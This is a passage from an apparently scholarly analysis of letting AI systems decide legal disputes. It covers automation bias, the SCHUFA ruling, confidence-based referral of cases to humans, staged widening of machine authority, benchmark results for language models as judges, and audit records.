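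The best evidence in the review is the first randomised trial of such scores in real courts, which covered 1,891 cases. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) notes that the trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. Some judges' decisions came with a score and others did not. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70 percent of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those in the control group. Judges would often have reached the same result without the score, so the 70 percent figure does not mean that it changed most decisions.

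The review's evidence that judges ignore risk scores doesn't show much about whether they would rewrite an AI adjudicator's fluent draft. A risk score is a single number about one question, and a judge who still has to decide the case can ignore it without effort. A drafted award already contains the result and the reasons, so the reviewer has to do extra work to disagree. The review also left out research on document generation and fully automated adjudication, and most of the tools it covers use simple statistics rather than modern AI.

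People may also rely on advice too much in some cases and too little in others. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, reports three experiments with 605 to 1,345 participants each. People overrode an algorithm when other evidence contradicted it, but were more inclined to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes. Something similar may have happened in Virginia. *Man and machine* describes a study by Stevenson and Doleac, which found that judges there departed from a sentencing tool more leniently for married or employed defendants and more harshly for Black defendants. The tool's influence also declined over time, the opposite of what automation bias would predict.

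Over-reliance and ignored advice are both failures to tell good advice from bad. The number of overrides doesn't measure that ability, as an example with 1,000 drafts shows. Suppose 100 of the drafts are wrong, and a change always turns a wrong draft into a right one or a right draft into a wrong one:

| Reviewer | Wrong drafts corrected | Right drafts spoiled | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100 |
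| Changes 100 drafts at random | 10 | 90 | 180 |
| Changes 100 drafts with some skill | 60 | 40 | 80 |

The second and third reviewers look equally independent, but the second nearly doubles the errors. Real judges also differ in this way. In a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, also covered in the review, a minority made better bail decisions than the algorithm recommended. These better judges were more cautious about releasing people charged with violence. The weaker judges more often jailed people with an address in another state, which was a poor indicator of risk.

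As a model becomes more accurate, a human who overrides it is more likely to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *Silicon Formalism* (2026), a follow-up to *Judge AI*, repeated another experiment on judges and found that a language model reached the legally correct outcome in every case, while the judges did so in 52 percent. If those judges had replaced all the model's answers with their own, nearly half the answers would have been wrong. The experiment had a known legal answer, so it doesn't show that a model would be as reliable with disputed facts. Still, an institution should find out whether its reviewers improve the model's drafts before it counts their approval as a safeguard. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* also reports that people can introduce errors into correct outputs, and that human-AI teams rarely do better than the AI alone.

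The evidence supports Green's argument better than it supports a simple fear of automation bias. Judges in Wisconsin were free to disagree with the algorithm and often did, yet their decisions were no more accurate with it than without it.

### Why judges can't oversee the system alone

When the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, courts will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In *Judges-in-the-loop*, Banks (2026) considered judges' professional duties, skills, motivations and biases, and concluded that the task is too big for them alone, even though the judges who use the system are the obvious candidates because they see each output and can accept, disregard or override it. Banks proposed a different way of involving them.

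Judges may not fully control the systems they use. *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026) gives this as a reason for moving responsibility to dedicated bodies, which would deal with a system's design as well as review its outputs.

A judge also sees too few cases to recognise a fault that affects many. In the earlier example, a misread contract clause caused wrong decisions in 5 percent of 40,000 cases. A judge who reviewed 400 of them would see about 20 wrong drafts, spread over a year and each with plausible reasons. Even a judge who corrected all 20 might not realise that colleagues were approving the other 1,980. To find the fault, someone has to compare cases across the whole court, which takes statistical skills that judges rarely have.

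An oversight body could also set the conditions that make individual approval worthwhile, such as a daily limit on the drafts each judge receives. But a body that can change the system can influence every ruling, so a ministry that appears before the court as a party should not run it. Judges could run it with technical staff, while each judge keeps the final say in individual cases. Although this arrangement does not solve the problem of the 1,000 drafts, it makes the body responsible for noticing it.

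### When a score is itself the decision

A rule that reserves only the final step for a human is based on the assumption that the decision is made at that step. The EU's Court of Justice rejected this assumption for credit scores in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA case, on December 7, 2023.

SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose her data and to erase some that she thought was wrong. The company disclosed her score and broadly outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

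Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions with significant effects on people. Software had calculated OQ's credit score, so the automation was not in doubt. The CJEU held that "decision" is broad enough to include such a score. The score also affected OQ significantly, because lenders drew "strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) observed that the judges relied here on the German court's description, according to which a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

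Calculating the score was therefore itself an automated decision, which Article 22 prohibits unless one of its exceptions applies. The CJEU also stated that this prohibition applies whether or not the person invokes it, which answers the older question of whether Article 22 is only a right to object.

The court ruled this way mainly to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's action had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain how the score worked, and the bank could not have explained it because banks generally don't know. People could then have lost their rights merely because two companies had divided the work.

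The same could happen to a benefits agency that buys scores from a software company. Suppose officials sign every refusal but refuse 98 percent of the claims that score below 40. The agency has formally followed a rule that reserves refusals for humans, but under the SCHUFA ruling the score itself probably counts as the decision. The software company would then need an exception under Article 22, such as a statute with safeguards, and would have to give the claimant an explanation.

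Rules that let a machine approve but not refuse have a similar weakness. If officials reject nearly everyone the machine does not approve, its failure to approve someone works like a low credit score. Such a rule could therefore breach Article 22 in the EU, even though the machine never formally refuses anyone.

The ruling's implications are less clear for an institution that runs its own drafting system. The CJEU stressed that three parties were involved, whereas an agency that both drafts and decides can't claim that someone else holds the explanation. The judgment also doesn't settle how to treat a careful reviewer. If 95 percent of drafts are right, a judge who reads every file and corrects every mistake will still approve 95 percent of them. Calling these the machine's decisions would be odd, because the judge would have refused a bad draft. The better test is whether the result would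 have changed if the machine had recommended something else, but an institution that can show only signatures will struggle to prove that the result would have been the same.

### Referral by confidence

An institution can let the machine decide the cases where its confidence is high and send the rest to a human, instead of asking humans to approve every decision. If 800 of Vos's 1,000 cases were decided without review, the judge would have 48 minutes for each of the other 200, enough to read the file. The drawback is that the machine would openly decide the 800 cases, which requires consent or a legal basis. A hasty human signature might have made that seem unnecessary.

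British Columbia's courts use a simple form of referral for paperwork. The Action Committee reports that software reads PDF forms and files them automatically, but flags doubtful parts for a person when its reading accuracy falls below a set threshold. So far the tool handles only responses to civil claims. Checking who should win a dispute would take a person longer than checking a misread date against the form.

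An AI adjudicator needs a number for its confidence, such as the probability it assigns to its preferred outcome. The institution sets a threshold, and the machine decides only the cases above it. Two measures describe the result:

- **Coverage** is the share of all cases that the machine decides itself.
- **Error among accepted cases** is the share of those decisions that are wrong.

Suppose the machine from the earlier cost example, which gets 12 percent of cases wrong, handles 1,000 cases. It is at least 95 percent confident in 500 of them and gets 10 wrong. In another 300, its confidence is between 80 and 95 percent, and it gets 30 wrong. It is less confident in the last 200 and gets 80 wrong. Humans get 8 percent wrong overall, but they also find some cases harder than others, so assume that they would make 16, 24 and 40 mistakes in the same three groups. Running the machine costs $100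 per case, and a human decision costs $1,500:

| Rule | Coverage | Error among accepted cases | Total errors, including humans' | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine decides everything | 100% | 12% | 120 | $100,000 |
| Machine decides at 80% confidence or more | 80% | 5% | 80 | $400,000 |
| Machine decides at 95% confidence or more | 50% | 2% | 74 | $850,000 |
| Humans decide everything | 0% | – | 80 | $1,500,000 |

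The 80 percent threshold produces as many errors as human adjudicators alone, at little more than a quarter of the cost. The stricter threshold makes the machine's record look much better but prevents only six more errors in total, because humans also struggle with many of the cases referred to them. An institution that reported only the error among accepted cases would hide how small the overall improvement is.

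*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on AI judges that grade the answers of other AI systems, for example by choosing the better of two replies. JEV, a commercial service, returns a probability for each possible verdict without giving reasons, and costs about four cents per 1,000 judgments. GPT-6, which costs about $12 per 1,000, judged the cases that JEV was unsure about.

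At a confidence threshold of 90 percent, JEV would have kept 3,744 of 4,850 items, or 77 percent. It got 5.3 percent of these wrong, and GPT-6 got 5.6 percent wrong. On the other 1,106, JEV was wrong 32 percent of the time and GPT-6 25 percent. JEV's confidence therefore identified the cases where a stronger judge would help, although GPT-6 also had a much higher error rate on those cases.

In a further test, the researchers fixed the threshold before looking at 1,610 new pairs of answers. JEV referred 31 percent of the pairs to GPT-6, and the combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41 percent of the cost. In a live trial on two kinds of task that were harder for JEV, it referred 74 percent, and the combination matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly but cost only a quarter less.

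A legal institution can't assume the same results, since these judges were grading answers rather than weighing evidence from opposing parties. A human also costs far more than GPT-6, so a fall in coverage would be much more expensive. The researchers' method of choosing thresholds still applies. For the live trial they used 100 examples with known answers from each kind of task, and they allowed for the uncertainty of such a small sample. In their simulations, allowing for it reduced the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45 percent to about 5 percent. An arbitration provider should set separate thresholds for construction and tenancy disputes, using cases of each type.

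The researchers also showed JEV each pair of answers in both orders. Its verdict changed with the order in 95 of 1,850 pairs, but its combined confidence reached 90 percent in only three of those. The same check would suit disputes well. An AI adjudicator could run a case a second time, reading the respondent's submission first, and refer the case to a human if the result changed.

### Confident errors

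Referring low-confidence cases to humans doesn't catch the mistakes that the machine makes with high confidence. In the worked example, ten people receive wrong decisions made with at least 95 percent confidence, and no human sees their cases. This is tolerable if such errors are rare and unrelated, but some kinds of case produce many of them.

Li and colleagues found one such weakness in JEV, whose accuracy fell from 85.4 percent when both answers had the same style to 76.6 percent when the worse answer was written more elaborately. GPT-6's accuracy barely changed. When JEV was at least 90 percent confident, 7.9 percent of its verdicts were wrong if the more elaborate answer was the worse one, compared with 1.5 percent if it was the better one. An AI adjudicator with the same weakness could favor a lender's polished submissions over a borrower's short, correct reply without triggering a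 referral.

The method failed when the judges had no reference material to check answers against. Without it, three AI systems judging whether general answers contained false statements agreed with human labels only 54 to 56 percent of the time, little better than guessing, but their average confidence was between 91 and 96 percent. JEV's confidence did not help distinguish its correct verdicts from its mistakes.

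An undefended claim could mislead an AI adjudicator. If a debtor never replies, every document in the file supports the lender, so the system has little basis for flagging the case as doubtful. It may then be least likely to refer the people who most need someone to look at their case.

A faulty rule also produces confident errors. Robodebt's software could average a yearly income without uncertainty, even when the average was poor evidence of earnings in a particular fortnight. Estonia's automated land permits had a similar fault.

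Raising the threshold does little about such cases. The institution needs rules that refer a case to humans regardless of the system's confidence, for example when one side has not responded, the case is of a type missing from the tests, or the documents contradict each other. It should also send humans a random sample of the cases the system is confident about, since otherwise nobody would discover a fault the rules did not anticipate.

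### Combining confidence with the stakes

A single confidence threshold treats a $500 dispute and a $500,000 dispute alike. The break-even formula can instead give each level of confidence its own value cap. The machine has already run by the time anyone knows its confidence, so a referral adds the full $1,500 cost of a human decision. Dividing that by the difference between the error rates in each group, with a harm factor of 1, gives:

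| Machine's confidence | Machine wrong | Human wrong | Refer when the sum exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 2% | 3.2% | No limit from the formula |
| 80% to 95% | 10% | 8% | $75,000 |
| Below 80% | 40% | 20% | $7,500 |

A $20,000 claim would therefore go to a human if the machine were 70 percent confident, but not if it were 90 percent confident. If each misplaced dollar did three dollars of harm, the two limits would fall to $25,000 and $2,500.

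An institution that applied the last row literally would let the machine decide a $2,000 claim even though it gets two in five such cases wrong. That may minimise the total cost, but the institution could hardly tell the losing party that it had adjudicated the dispute. It should set a minimum confidence for claims of any size, and below that either pay a human to decide or ask the parties for more evidence.

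The top row also needs an ordinary value cap on top of the confidence rule. It is based on only 500 cases, with ten observed errors, which is too small a sample to justify unlimited awards. A single confident error in a very large case could cost more than the system saves in a year.

Stakes other than money need their own rules. For example, an eviction order should go to a human even if the machine is 99 percent confident that the tenant owes rent.

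## Widening a machine's authority in stages

Value caps and confidence thresholds limit what a machine may decide, but an institution also needs a way to change those limits as it learns more. Under graduated delegation, the institution first gives the machine authority over minor decisions and expands that authority only as evidence of the machine's performance builds up.

### The argument for starting small

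The argument has four premises:

1. Nobody knows how well a machine will decide real cases until it has worked on some.
2. Small cases reveal its faults cheaply.
3. An institution can still reverse its early mistakes.
4. Judges, officials, lawyers and the public need time to learn what the machine does well and badly.

An institution can discover the same fault in a machine from small claims as from large ones, so it should prefer to discover it in small claims, where mistakes do less financial harm. Suppose a machine gets five more cases in every hundred wrong than humans do, and nobody knows this yet. Over 1,000 cases, it makes 50 extra mistakes. If each mistake awards the whole sum to the wrong party, the total wrongly awarded is $100,000 when the average claim is $2,000, and $2.5 million when it is $50,000.

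Reversing mistakes takes staff as well as money. An agency can reopen 1,000 cases, but perhaps not 200,000, especially if it has stopped hiring officials to decide them.

The fourth premise is less reliable, because experience can also make people careless. A reviewer who has approved 500 good drafts may read the next one less closely. Vos forecasts that programs will decide many routine cases as reliably as judges, and that the parties' acceptance will "rapidly become automatic". Automatic acceptance is weak evidence that the machine should have more authority.

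These premises support starting with small cases, but they support moving to larger ones only if success in small cases predicts success in larger ones. That assumption is the weakest step in the argument.

### Five stages

A full ladder could look like this:

| Stage | What the machine does | What the institution learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Parallel running | Decides copies of real cases, with no effect on anyone | How often the machine is wrong |
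| 2. Drafting | Writes a draft for a human who has already read the file and formed a view | Which kinds of draft need correcting |
| 3. Deciding with approval | Proposes a result that takes effect once a human accepts it | Whether reviewers catch its mistakes |
| 4. Deciding with appeal | Makes decisions that take effect unless a party goes to a human | How parties behave when the machine has real power |
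| 5. Higher caps | Does the same for larger sums or new types of case | Whether its accuracy holds as the stakes rise |

In parallel running, the human decides without seeing the machine's answer, so neither influences the other. But the parties are still writing for a human, so this stage can't show whether they would learn to exploit the machine's weaknesses.

The second and third stages may use the same software. They differ in whether the human forms a view before reading the draft or only checks the draft. The AAA's AI Arbitrator went from simulated cases straight to the third stage.

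The largest jump is from the third stage to the fourth, because most cases then reach no human. An institution can make the jump smaller by first dropping human approval for a random tenth of cases. If qualified people later check a sample from both groups, the institution can compare the results to see how many mistakes the reviewers had been preventing.

If an outcome, such as a prison sentence, is reserved for humans on legal or moral grounds, the machine's authority should stop at the second or third stage, however good its record.

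### Tests for moving up and down

The institution should write its tests before it sees any results, since otherwise it will be tempted to accept whatever the machine achieved. A machine should move up only if:

- qualified people have worked out the right answers to a random sample of cases without seeing the machine's
- the upper bound on its error rate, not just the measured rate, is low enough for the next stage
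- the same is true for each side and for each large group of people
- the sample includes cases of the kind that the next stage would add
- the version tested is the version that will decide

The overturn rate can't replace these tests, because it is zero when reviewers approve everything unread.

Reducing a machine's authority should take less evidence than widening it, because a needless reduction wastes some money and time, while a late one means more wrong decisions. After one grave error, such as an order against the wrong person, the machine should stop deciding that type of case until someone has explained the error. A new version of the model should go back to parallel running, though perhaps for a shorter time.

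For ordinary errors, the institution can decide in advance how many mistakes will trigger a return to human approval. Suppose it accepts an error rate of 8 percent and checks 100 random decisions a month. It could set the threshold at 15 mistakes in a month's sample. A sample would reach that threshold in about one month in 75 if the true error rate were still 8 percent, and in roughly two months out of three if the rate had doubled to 16 percent. The return to human approval should be automatic, because the officials who introduced the system may be reluctant to admit that it has got worse.

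### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government bases its rules on what a decision can do to people. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it uses a system, and must publish the results. The assessment is a questionnaire whose score places the system at one of four impact levels, from little to very high.

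The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* bases a system's impact level on its effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, and on the sustainability of ecosystems. The level also depends on how long a decision's effects last and whether anyone can reverse them. A system that can suspend a payment for a week should therefore score lower than an otherwise similar system that can end it permanently.

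Requirements increase with a system's level. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, level 1 systems need no peer review, while systems at levels 2 and 3 need review by at least one expert. The number of experts should increase with the impact. A system may decide without direct human involvement at levels 1 and 2, but a human must make the final decision at levels 3 and 4.

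The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers systems that only support a decision, even when an officer makes the final one. A department therefore can't avoid the directive by having an official sign each decision. This broader scope is the main difference from Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies only to solely automated decisions.

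Under the directive, a system does not move to a different level by performing well. If its decisions belong at level 3, a human must still make the final decision, even after the system has gone ten years without a mistake. The levels set the highest stage a machine may reach, and graduated delegation governs how it gets there. A department that wants to expand a system must update the assessment, as it must whenever the system's functions or scope change. *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which contains revisions the government drafted in November 2024, would also require someone to approve the assessment. The earlier text required only that it be completed and released.

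### Lessons from administrative law

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on legislatures' long experience of delegating decisions to expert agencies to ask when AI systems should help decide how to govern AI. An expert agency knows more about its field than the legislature that created it or the courts that review it, and it may drift from its assigned purpose. People who rely on an advanced AI system face both problems.

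American law limits the power Congress delegates to agencies. Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it must be extremely explicit when delegating questions of major importance. Courts that can't judge a technical decision can still check whether the agency considered all the evidence and gave its true reasons, not a justification it invented later. The people affected can also comment before the agency makes a rule. Caputo suggests treating AI systems similarly and ruling out some delegations altogether, or allowing them only with close human oversight.

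Caputo calls the analysis preliminary, and its examples involve questions such as how a company should divide its safety testing, not court cases. But the first lesson applies easily to an AI adjudicator. The instruction "Decide small disputes fairly" gives it almost no guidance. A more useful instruction would be "Decide whether a landlord may keep a deposit of up to $2,000 under these rules, and refer any case involving a disability," because it specifies what the machine should do and what a reviewer should check.

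It is harder to require an adjudicator to give its true reasons. In the war crimes experiment that Posner and Saran repeated with a language model, sympathy for the defendant influenced the human judges, but none mentioned it in their written reasons. A machine's stated reasons may also be incomplete. With a machine, though, an institution can rerun the case without the detail that made the defendant likeable and see whether the result changes, which it can't do with a judge who has already read the file.

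### How well AI judges perform

Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of four versions of the war crimes appeal. The model differed most from the judges when the defendant was sympathetic but precedent supported the conviction. It upheld the conviction in all 25 runs of that version, while only 40 percent of the judges did. Three of the 31 judges wrote reasons that contradicted their decisions, which the model never did.

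The model upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs when precedent supported doing so, but also in about three-quarters of runs when precedent supported overturning it. Posner and Saran suspect it is biased towards upholding whatever the lower court decided. A machine with that bias would be poorly suited to hearing appeals, even if it looked accurate in a test where most of the convictions were sound.

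The follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, used a more ordinary dispute. A passenger had suffered $750,000 in pain and other non-financial harm in a car accident. Kansas law limited such damages to $250,000 and Nebraska law did not, so the judge had to choose which state's law applied. In some versions, the court sat in Wyoming, which uses the law of the place where the accident happened. In others, it sat in South Dakota, which uses the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The designers took this to be the state where both parties lived.

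Of 61 federal judges given 50 minutes each, 52 percent reached the result that the designers considered correct. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each reached it in all 200 runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92 percent, GPT-4o 90 percent, o4-mini 79 percent, and GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout 50 percent each.

A newer test covers real criminal cases. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JusticeAxis*, collected 256 concluded cases from 18 countries and used 128 of them to compare models. Each model received recordings or descriptions of them, images, written evidence, candidate statutes and comparable precedents. It had to name the charge, the disposition (the kind of outcome) and the exact sentence, without seeing what the court had decided:

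| Model | Charge correct | Disposition correct | Exact sentence correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 89% | 97% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83% | 92% | 74% |
| Grok 4.6 | 80% | 91% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 87% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59% | 73% | 37% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 48% | 63% | 29% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 33% | 40% | 18% |

The models also failed in different ways. For every case, lawyers had written two flawed judgments: a rigid one that applied the statute without regard to the circumstances, and an unsupported one that relied on legal grounds without support. When the commercial models failed, they mostly came closer to the rigid judgment, while the three weakest models in the table more often came closer to the unsupported one. GPT-5.6 failed in eight cases by this measure, and in seven of them it came closer to the rigid judgment. If it handled real sentencing, its mistakes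 would therefore tend to affect people with unusual circumstances.

A better-organised system can make up for a weaker model. Tu and colleagues built a system in which separate agents establish each element of an offence before another agent decides. This design raised Qwen's accuracy on charges from 48 to 79 percent, so an institution should test the whole system it plans to use, not just the model inside it.

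### What agreement with the law shows

These results show that the best models can read a long file, find the governing rule and apply it consistently, which the judges in the two experiments did not fully manage. These tasks make up most of the work in many routine cases.

These results show less about whether the models judge well. Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota cases had only one right answer, because the state's test lets a judge weigh several connections. Some judges may have used that discretion to spare a badly injured woman the Kansas limit. Judges applied the limit in 31 percent of cases, although the designers' reading of the law called for it in 46 percent. Whether GPT-5's perfect score makes it the better judge depends partly on whether judges should ever bend the law to avoid an unjust result.

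The two experiments also supplied the facts, so they did not test whether a model could tell which of two witnesses was lying. *JusticeAxis* comes closer, because the models had to work out what had happened from the evidence. But its standard is what one court decided, which may be wrong. It also has no human comparison, so nobody knows how often a second judge would have chosen exactly the same sentence. The outcomes were already public, so some may have been in the models' training data. The 85 percent match on exact sentences is high enough to justify checking.

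GPT-5's 200 correct runs all came from one dispute, which it decided in eight versions, 25 times each. The repetitions show that its answer was stable, but they give little evidence of how it would decide a different dispute.

### From small cases to large ones

A machine can have a perfect record and still lack a skill that the next stage requires. GPT-4.1 was right every time on South Dakota cases and wrong every time on Wyoming cases, possibly because it always chose the law of the state where the people lived. An institution that had tested it only on South Dakota cases would have measured 100 percent accuracy and given it more authority.

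Large cases often involve more things that can go wrong, as well as more money. A $2,000 dispute about a deposit may depend on a few photographs and an inventory, while a $2 million dispute about a defective building may involve several contracts, conflicting experts and a question that no court has answered.

Parties also argue harder when they have more at stake. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) studied how much the quality of an argument influences an AI judge. The study used 15 appeals in which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. Four models of varying skill wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 model set-ups acted as judge. The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so each would have won about half the time if its skill had made no difference.

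The stronger advocate typically won between 58 and 71 percent of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63 and just over 90 percent of the time. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11 percent of trials for the most stable judge and 58 percent for the least stable.

Some of this influence is desirable, since a judge should respond to a good argument. The study didn't test human judges, whom skilled lawyers presumably influence too. But a machine that performs well when two people describe a dispute in their own words may do worse when one side has paid experts to find the most persuasive framing. This difference between small and large cases may shrink, since, as Vos notes, people already use chatbots to prepare their claims. A tenant with a good model may argue nearly as well as a landlord's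 lawyer, even in a $500 dispute.

The institution can avoid relying on this prediction by returning to parallel running before each increase. If it wants to raise the cap from $10,000 to $50,000, it should first let the machine decide copies of cases in that range while humans make the real decisions. It can also have skilled lawyers argue the losing side of old cases and see whether the machine's decision changes. Testing takes time because large cases are scarce. If only 2 percent of 10,000 cases a year exceed $100,000, only 200 such cases arise each year.

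### Rare grave errors

Some errors, such as evicting a family that has paid its rent, are so serious that even a very low rate matters. A clean record is reassuring only if it is long enough for such rare errors to have shown up.

If each case has a probability *p* of containing a grave error, the chance of finding none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that is still plausible at the usual 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent. For small values of *p*, that gives:

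**Upper bound on the rate of grave errors ≈ 3 ÷ number of clean cases**

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. The required record grows quickly as the acceptable rate falls:

| Cases with no grave error | Rate that the record cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

A provider that decides 500 cases a year would need 60 years to reach 30,000. If it found one grave error, it would need about 47,000 cases to establish the same bound. If its checks detected only half of all grave errors, it would need 60,000 cases even with no errors found.

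The formula also assumes that the cases are independent and that the machine stays the same. Thirty thousand nearly identical parking disputes are little evidence of how a machine would handle evictions, and a model update may make the old record irrelevant. GPT-5's 200 error-free runs in the accident case rule out an error rate above 1.5 percent only if each run counts as an independent case. If they count as eight cases, they rule out only rates above about 31 percent, and even eight is too high a count for versions of a single dispute.

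Nobody has checked 30,000 decisions by any one judge, so requiring such a record from a machine holds it to a standard that no human judge has met. But a machine's blind spot affects far more cases than a single judge's.

For most institutions, then, a good record can't justify letting a machine order the gravest outcomes alone. They can look for grave errors by writing difficult cases designed to cause them. This finds faults much faster than waiting for them to appear in ordinary cases, but it doesn't show how common the faults are. Until institutions have much more evidence, they should have a human decide whether to order the gravest outcomes.

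### The cost of waiting

Longer testing means people go without decisions for longer. McCormack, the AAA's president, objects to delay because many people with disputes now get no decision from anyone. Courts could never hear every dispute in England and Wales, where Vos estimates that about 15 million people have some kind of civil dispute each year, even if it is only an argument about an eBay purchase.

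Waiting to give a machine authority can do a lot of harm. Suppose 2,000 workers a year give up claims for $800 in unpaid wages because the human procedure is too expensive. If an institution spends three years testing a cheaper machine procedure, 6,000 workers get nothing and their employers keep $4.8 million. Cautious officials are rarely blamed for this delay, because nobody can point to a wrong decision.

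This is a good argument against demanding the same evidence for every type of case. A machine does not need a record of 30,000 clean cases to decide an $800 wage claim, and a test on a few hundred can justify a cap far above that sum. The ladder should let such claims reach the fourth stage within months, particularly if the worker can still choose a human. The argument is much weaker for evictions and prison sentences, where the person affected usually does not want a faster decision. It also offers little support for automating debt cases, because a cheaper procedure may expose debtors to more claims.

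### Whether simple cases should stay human

Some critics reject even the first steps. *Why AI shouldn't decide simple court cases* (2026), an article from The Conversation republished by Stuff, treats being judged by a human as a fundamental principle of justice. It argues that adjudication means hearing people and weighing their accounts as well as reaching a result, and that AI cannot recognise suffering, credibility, remorse or vulnerability as a human can. It also objects to dividing cases into simple and complex, however practical that looks.

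One objection to graduated delegation is that someone must identify the simple cases before anyone has looked at them closely. A claim for scraped walls looks simple until the tenant mentions that she uses a wheelchair. The institution can respond by letting either party move a case to a human at any time, and by counting how often cases classed as simple turn out not to be.

The claim that only a human hearing counts as justice is less convincing when applied to every kind of dispute. Two companies that disagree about whether a delivery arrived need someone to read the tracking record, and neither company can suffer or feel remorse. The claim is stronger for a tenant or a benefit claimant, who may need someone to notice a difficulty that they have not described. No test result can persuade someone who holds this view about all disputes, so the argument for widening a machine's authority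 in stages persuades only people who already accept that a machine may decide some cases.

### Pressure to widen authority

The third objection is that a machine's authority will only widen, because the savings are immediate and the harm is hard to see. Vos thinks "basic economics" makes it inevitable that machines will inform or direct routine decisions, and guesses this will go further than many people now imagine. He also warns that pressure to adopt machines, especially where courts have large backlogs, may keep people from considering carefully enough whether the machines suit the type of case.

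Two California courts are early examples of this pressure. The Los Angeles County Superior Court began testing the Learned Hand program in February 2026 under a contract worth about $314,000. CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026) reported that six judges and their research attorneys were using it mainly to research civil cases, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings. A court spokesperson said the tests used motions that judges had already decided, which would make them a form of parallel running. But the contract also allows tests on live cases.

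The contract includes a plan to test the program in criminal, family and probate cases. In criminal cases, it covers motions to exclude evidence from trial and motions to challenge convictions. It would also permit use on petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence as racially biased. The court and the company both denied any plans for that.

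By late May 2026, the court had not published a test for extending the program from civil to criminal or family cases, and officials would not describe their criteria in detail. David Slayton, the court's executive officer, said that it would evaluate the program every quarter and would not extend it "until the court leadership is comfortable". A spokesperson later said that the court expects the same of the program as of law clerks, including accurate research, sound analysis and neutral writing. These expectations are sensible, but they don't include an error rate, a sample size or a result that would stop the expansion. The company said it tests for accuracy and bias, but it had not published the results.

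Shlomo Klapper, the company's chief executive, proposed starting the other court, in Riverside County, with a common civil motion and then expanding "quickly once we earn our stripes". He asked the court to list the work that caused it "the most pain". The court suggested the criminal cases with the largest paper records, such as challenges to death sentences and decisions to revoke parole. The court's chief executive later said the court had no set criteria for expansion because it did not yet know whether expansion was likely.

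Choosing a program's next task by workload can bring it to the gravest cases first, since they often have the thickest files. This can be reasonable when the program only writes a research memo, because a judge needs the most help with the longest file. But the Los Angeles contract also covers tentative rulings, and one judge there feared that colleagues would "get stuck to that initial analysis".

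Institutions sometimes take back authority they have delegated. In 1984, the US Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. It ended that practice in 2024, partly because, in Caputo's account, agencies had too much autonomy and too little oversight. But the reversal took forty years, and the courts that took the power back still had judges who could use it, which would not be true of a court that had stopped appointing them.

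One remedy is to let the machine's authority expire. If a rule gives it power over claims up to $10,000 for two years, someone has to present fresh evidence to renew that power, or the cases return to humans. This works only if the institution keeps enough people who regularly decide such cases. Sending them a random tenth of the cases would preserve their skills. It would add an average of $140 per case at the costs in the earlier examples, which were $1,500 for a human decision and $100 for a machine decision.

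## Auditing whether the limits hold

An institution that wants to renew or widen an AI adjudicator's authority needs auditors to check both whether the system stayed within its limits and whether those limits are still right. A system can obey a $10,000 cap in every case and still make too many mistakes to justify a cap that high, or it can decide well but take cases reserved for humans. Auditors can check compliance largely from records, but to find out whether a cap is too high or too low, they have to decide cases again.

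### Records and automatic blocks

The auditor has to be able to reconstruct each case as it stood when the machine handled it:

| Record | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Sum at stake at filing and at decision | Whether a case outgrew the cap after the machine took it |
| Type of outcome | Whether the machine ordered something reserved for a human |
| Version of the model and its instructions | Which cases a faulty version affected |
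| Draft, final text and the author of each change | What the human reviewer altered |
| Time the reviewer spent on each document | Whether the reviewer could have read the file |

A claim filed at $9,000 may reach $14,000 once the claimant adds a second invoice, and a log with only the first figure would not show that the claim had passed a cap between the two amounts. Recorded review times can overstate how long someone spent reading, because people leave files open while they do other things, but someone who approved a 60-page case in 90 seconds did not read it.

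Case records don't explain why someone changed the system. For that, Caputo proposes a "Model and System Dossier", which an agency would keep for each AI system it relies on. The dossier would contain the system's test results, the source of its data, a log of every change and the name of the responsible official. It would also cover whether human reviewers use their discretion in practice.

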